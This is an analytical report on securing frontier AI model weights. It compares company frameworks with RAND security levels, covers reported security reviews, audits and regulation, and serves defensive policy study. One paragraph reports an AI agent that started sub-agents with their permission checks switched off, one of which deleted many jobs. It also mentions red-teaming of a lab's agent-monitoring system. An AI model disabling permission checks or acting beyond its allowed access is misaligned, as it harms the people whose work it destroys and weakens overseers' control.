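The ten cases also include no example of the threat at the centre of the ownership debate, in which a compute provider's staff or management take a customer's weights. The nearest well-known case is the 2019 theft of data on about 100 million people from the American bank Capital One. The thief, Paige Thompson, had worked until 2016 for Amazon's cloud business, which hosted the data. But Thompson got in through a mistake in the bank's settings, not through access left over from the job. The case suggests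 that a renter's own errors can matter more than its provider's staff, but it reveals little about what a provider could do if it wanted the data.

The leaked weights of Meta's LLaMA and an old Mistral model came from people who had received copies legitimately. A covert theft would be much harder to see, because the original file stays in place and a state that had copied it would have reason to use it quietly. Even Microsoft, whose security teams are far larger than any lab's, could not work out how it had lost a key. If companies noticed half of all thefts of weights and half of those became public (both figures are invented), the chance that none of three thefts was publicly known would be 0.75³, or about 42%.

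## What security levels firms have promised and reached

Owning every layer helps protect the weights only if the company uses that control. Outsiders can learn some of what a company has chosen to do from its published safety framework. The framework names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and explains what the company will do once a model has them, including how well it will guard the weights. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to publish one.

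### Google's "Security Level 2+"

Google owns more of the stack than any other developer, and it states its aims in RAND's terms. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of which dates from April, lists "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model without safeguards could contribute to severe harm. Google recommends a level of weight security for each:

- SL2+ for models that substantially help people to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out damaging cyberattacks, or to manipulate people on a large scale.
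- SL3 for models that have already made AI progress much faster than its historical rate.
- SL4 for models that could do all the work of any Google team researching AI, at about the same cost.

Google added SL2+ to the scale, combining SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google's examples include a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, simulated attacks by skilled groups and a response team on duty at all hours. RAND puts insiders and criminal syndicates at SL3, so SL2+ addresses some of the same attackers as SL3.

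However, Google matches its levels to RAND's goals, not to the lists of measures that RAND calls benchmarks. Google notes that RAND describes the benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. This is a fair reading, but it means a company could describe its security as SL3 without the two independent layers in RAND's benchmark.

Google says it stops at SL2+ for weapons because the people who would gain most from a model's help have few or moderate resources and are unlikely to be able to steal the weights themselves. This argument assumes that the thief and the user are the same person. But a capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell them or post them online, where anyone could download them, as happened with LLaMA.

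Google accepts that states might want the weights for cyberattacks, but argues that higher security and its "costs to innovation" are probably not justified because defenders will also have AI and society will adapt. For models that speed up AI research, it expects most of the gain to come from combining models with a company's own systems and working methods, which a thief of the weights wouldn't get. But a rival lab or a state programme would already have its own systems in which to use the weights.

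Google also allows itself exceptions. It can accept a lower security level if it judges its existing protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers give similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If every developer used the first exception, each could justify its own security by citing the others', and none would have to reach the recommended level. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

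Owning the site should help most with measures such as isolating the weights and strengthening the data centre, which Google includes in its description of SL4. But Google doesn't recommend SL4 until a model could replace its research teams, and even then it says the whole field must adopt the level together. Google says its actual security may often exceed its recommendations, but it doesn't publish a rating of the level it has reached.

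### What the other companies have promised

Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their frameworks in February 2025, shortly before an AI summit in Paris. The table gives each company's aims as of the date shown, and the older documents may not match what those companies do now.

| Company | Type | Aim for the weights | Which models | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (April 2026) | Integrated | SL2+, SL3 or SL4 | SL2+ for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation; SL3 and SL4 for AI research | Google's own governance bodies, with penetration tests |
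| Microsoft (February 2025) | Integrated | Stop most cybercrime groups and insiders at "high" risk; stricter measures at "critical" risk, still to be worked out | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy | Internal audit and the board |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Integrated | No RAND level; relies on the security of its cloud, plus further safeguards | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Senior executives |
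| Meta (February 2025) | Integrated | No RAND level; few people have access, with protection against hacking as far as is practicable | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Meta's leadership |
| xAI (August 2025) | Integrated | Stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state | Its critical model information in general | xAI staff responsible for each risk |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Specialised | Its own "High" standard; no RAND level | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Internal advisory group and a board committee |
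| Anthropic (July 2026) | Specialised | Keep up ASL-3; recommends about SL4 for the whole industry | ASL-3 for help with known chemical and biological weapons; SL4 once AI can automate research | Anthropic, with outside reviews of parts of its risk reports |

Most of the companies that name an attacker aim to stop criminals and other groups without state backing. These are Google (at SL2+), Microsoft (at "high" risk), xAI and Anthropic. Google and Microsoft also aim to stop insiders, while Anthropic excludes insiders with access to the systems that process its weights, so the integrated firms have promised slightly more on this point. No company in the table promises SL5, and the two that mention SL4 want the rest of the industry to adopt it too.

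The promises show no other clear advantage for owners. Amazon and Meta own far more infrastructure than OpenAI, but like OpenAI they set security goals that an outsider cannot place on RAND's scale. Meta's promise is especially flexible because what counts as practicable depends partly on how much Meta is willing to spend.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, graded nine companies in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but not Microsoft or Amazon. Anthropic got a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. For safety frameworks alone, the grades in the same order were B−, C+, C, C− and D. As a group, the two specialised labs did slightly better than the three integrated firms, but Mistral, a much smaller specialised lab, had the lowest overall score of the nine. The index covers safety practice as a whole, so a company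 could earn a good mark for openness despite weak security. The institute also found that even the industry's leaders in safety were retreating from earlier commitments.

### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how well the two labs protect themselves, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at that level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) places both below SL3.

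Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, which is a serious limitation. An outside reviewer can study published policies, past breaches and the accounts of people who have worked there, but can't test whether copying a checkpoint would set off an alarm. The reviewers may have missed secret defences or weaknesses that only an insider could find, so the objection is a reason to trust the rating less but doesn't show that the true level is higher. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's report.

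Even so, the rating is close to what one would expect from Anthropic's own policy. RAND includes insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop, but Anthropic's ASL-3 protections don't cover insiders with access to the weights. Anthropic could therefore fall a little short of SL3 even if those protections worked perfectly.

A full rating of either lab would also have to cover the compute providers' machines that hold its weights. The press accounts don't explain whether or how the reviewers assessed Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's data centres, or which weaknesses lowered the scores. If the reviewers did count those sites, weaknesses at integrated firms may account for some of the shortfall.

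The accounts contain no rating for Google, Microsoft, Meta or xAI. The public evidence therefore lacks the central comparison in the ownership debate, between an integrated firm and a specialised lab rated by the same reviewers using the same method. Google's absence is not evidence that it would have scored better, and a score slightly below SL3 would meet its own SL2+ recommendation.

### What Anthropic says about its own defences

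Anthropic had already conceded much of this in August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) has an appendix on the security of its weights, which the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is describes in some detail in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard still does not cover theft by sophisticated insiders or by states that break in using a chain of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet meet a higher standard that covers them. Anthropic can judge its own defences well, but it has no obvious way to inspect Google's, so its claim about Google is an informed opinion.

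The appendix lists ten controls:

1. Egress limits cap how fast data can leave.
2. Two people must approve any access to weights.
3. Computers run only programs on an approved list.
4. Staff log in with physical security keys.
5. Only authorised devices can connect.
6. Restrictions apply to where files may sit in cloud storage.
7. Accounts with powerful cloud permissions must log in again every hour, so a stolen login soon stops working.
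8. Barriers divide the network, so an intruder in one part can't move freely into the others.
9. A central system monitors activity and looks for anything unusual.
10. The network rejects powerful commands that come from unapproved locations.

Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but blacked them out in the public version, and ai.rud.is notes that the company does not identify which six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether, for example, two people must approve access everywhere or only on some systems. Publishing the caveats would help attackers, which is a good reason to keep them secret. Anthropic had already named egress limits and control over the software on staff computers among its main measures when it introduced ASL-3 in 2025.

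Most of the ten controls defend against someone who has hijacked an Anthropic employee's account or computer, as happened in many of the known breaches at other companies. They would do much less against a compute provider. Hourly logins and storage restrictions work through the provider's own cloud systems, so Anthropic depends on the provider to enforce them. The list published by ai.rud.is does not include confidential computing, the barrier that comes closest to shutting a provider out, though Anthropic may use it at some sites.

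Anthropic expects the job to get harder for several reasons. The one that bears directly on ownership is that the attack surface grows as new computing comes online at providers whose security is at different stages of maturity. As an invented example, suppose a lab has three experienced providers, each with an independent 0.5% yearly chance of a theft, and adds a new one with a 5% chance. The lab's yearly risk rises from about 1.5% to about 6.4%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the new provider's weaker security, so the number of providers is a poor guide to risk without some knowledge of how secure each one is.

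An integrated firm that builds quickly has new sites too, and Google leases some of its data centres. But a firm that runs its own sites can impose the same rules on all of them and keep its best weights out of a new building until the building is ready. Anthropic can also keep its weights out of a site it doesn't trust, but it then loses the use of computing power it has rented.

Anthropic also expects its models' capabilities to improve faster than defences do, which would help attackers. It thinks that stricter checks on customers and protection against distillation make weights more tempting to steal, because they close easier ways to get at a model's abilities.

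Because Claude Mythos 5 was skilled at cyberattacks, Anthropic offered it by invitation only, while it put Claude Fable 5 on general release with stronger filters. According to ai.rud.is, the two models have identical weights. The filters that separate them stay on Anthropic's servers, so anyone who stole Fable 5's weights from any site that served it would have had the restricted model.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, the August report refers to a "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that Anthropic will use only internally. A specialised lab can therefore keep its best weights out of its products, as an integrated firm can, although it may still have to do so on rented machines.

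Other Claude models get less protection. As of the February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, the company still kept Claude Sonnet 4, then in wide commercial use, under its lighter ASL-2 measures. This follows its policy, because Anthropic judged that model noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry. "Anthropic's security level" therefore refers to the protection of its stronger models.

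A stated control may also not cover everyone. The August report describes a case in which Anthropic was not logging or automatically monitoring an employee's use of AI. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted many jobs. Anthropic discovered the gap because of the deletion, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented this, but its monitoring still does not cover all staff and all use of sensitive clusters. Nobody reported a loss of weights, but an agent that copied files instead of deleting jobs would have been harder to notice.

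### Why companies spend less than they could

Security takes time as well as money. A researcher who needs a colleague's approval to open a checkpoint has to wait, and a team that can't connect its cluster to the internet has to carry in every dataset and software update. If such rules slowed a lab's research by a tenth, the lab would lose about five weeks a year. A lead over competitors can be that short, so managers will be reluctant to accept the rules unless their rivals do too. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the Financial Times report, warns that stronger security could cost OpenAI and Anthropic dearly.

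Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between the dangers that the labs describe and what they spend on cybersecurity. According to Faisal, she thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it. Outsiders can't check the size of the mismatch without published security budgets. But Google's reasoning for SL2+ weighs stronger protection against harm to innovation, which is direct evidence that a company with plenty of money also accepts less security to protect innovation.

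Invented figures can illustrate Nevo's point that a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft. Suppose that stealing a certain model would do $100 billion of harm, $10 billion of it to the developer, and that a security programme costing $500 million a year would cut the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 2%. The programme would save society an average of $3 billion a year, six times its cost, but it would save the developer only $300 million, so the developer would lose money by paying for it.

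Google could afford the $500 million more easily than a young lab could, but the programme would be just as poor an investment. Its value to a company depends on how much of the harm falls on that company. If a specialised lab with one important product would bear $20 billion of the loss, the programme would save it $600 million a year and be worth buying. But a company that sells cloud computing might lose customers who concluded that their own data was unsafe. It isn't clear which type of company has more at stake.

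Anthropic and Google both call for common standards to address the competitive side of the problem. Google stresses that its measures will have limited benefit to society unless the whole field adopts them, because a thief can steal the least protected of several similar models. That is true, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others. A legal requirement would remove that reason if someone could check that companies complied.

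### Standards and the people who check them

An integrated firm has no outside cloud provider that could demand security checks, but its customers do ask for some. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell cloud services to banks and governments, which want independent evidence of security. The common forms are SOC 2, in which an accounting firm tests the controls a company says it has, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security. OpenAI and Anthropic also have such reports or certificates for their business products. Meta and xAI sell less computing to outsiders, so fewer customers can demand them.

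These audits cover much of what goes wrong in practice, such as old accounts and missing approvals. But the company largely chooses which systems the auditor examines, and the audits don't test whether a state could copy a trillion-weight model. The Foundation for American Innovation found that no widely used standard was written for AI training, which applies both to companies that own their infrastructure and to those that rent it.

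The US government goes further when it approves clouds for classified work. Amazon opened an isolated region for top-secret data in 2014, after winning a CIA contract, and Microsoft and Google have since gained approval for top-secret work too. These approvals are probably the best outside evidence that integrated firms can run highly secure sites when a customer insists on it and sends its own inspectors. They don't show that the firms keep their own frontier weights at such sites. Specialised labs can also use these sites as tenants. In 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies.

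The SL5 standard and RAND's SL3 standard for protecting model weights are both still drafts. Google's framework shows why a finished SL3 standard is needed, since two companies can now claim "SL3" with quite different measures. A standard would give auditors requirements to test one by one. SL3 also matters because OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or just below it.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, with access to unpublished material from Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk. According to ai.rud.is, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

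Neither review was about weight theft, but both reviewers had the access that RAND reportedly lacked. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have asked for an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when thezvi wrote about the report and advised it to request one next time. Anthropic now publishes its plans for better security as "public goals", which thezvi distinguishes from commitments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An auditor can check whether Anthropic has met a goal, but Anthropic would not be breaking a promise if it missed one.

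Ownership affects how easy such an inspection would be. One Google executive could admit an auditor to the company's chips, data centres and cloud software, or just as easily refuse. Anthropic would need permission from every provider that holds its weights. These providers compete with Anthropic and may not want an auditor to tell a rival how their data centres work.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state groups. It exempts models less capable than one whose weights are already public. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. In August 2026, the EU gained the power to fine developers that break the underlying law.

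Under the same code, developers report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within about five days. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it requires them to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.
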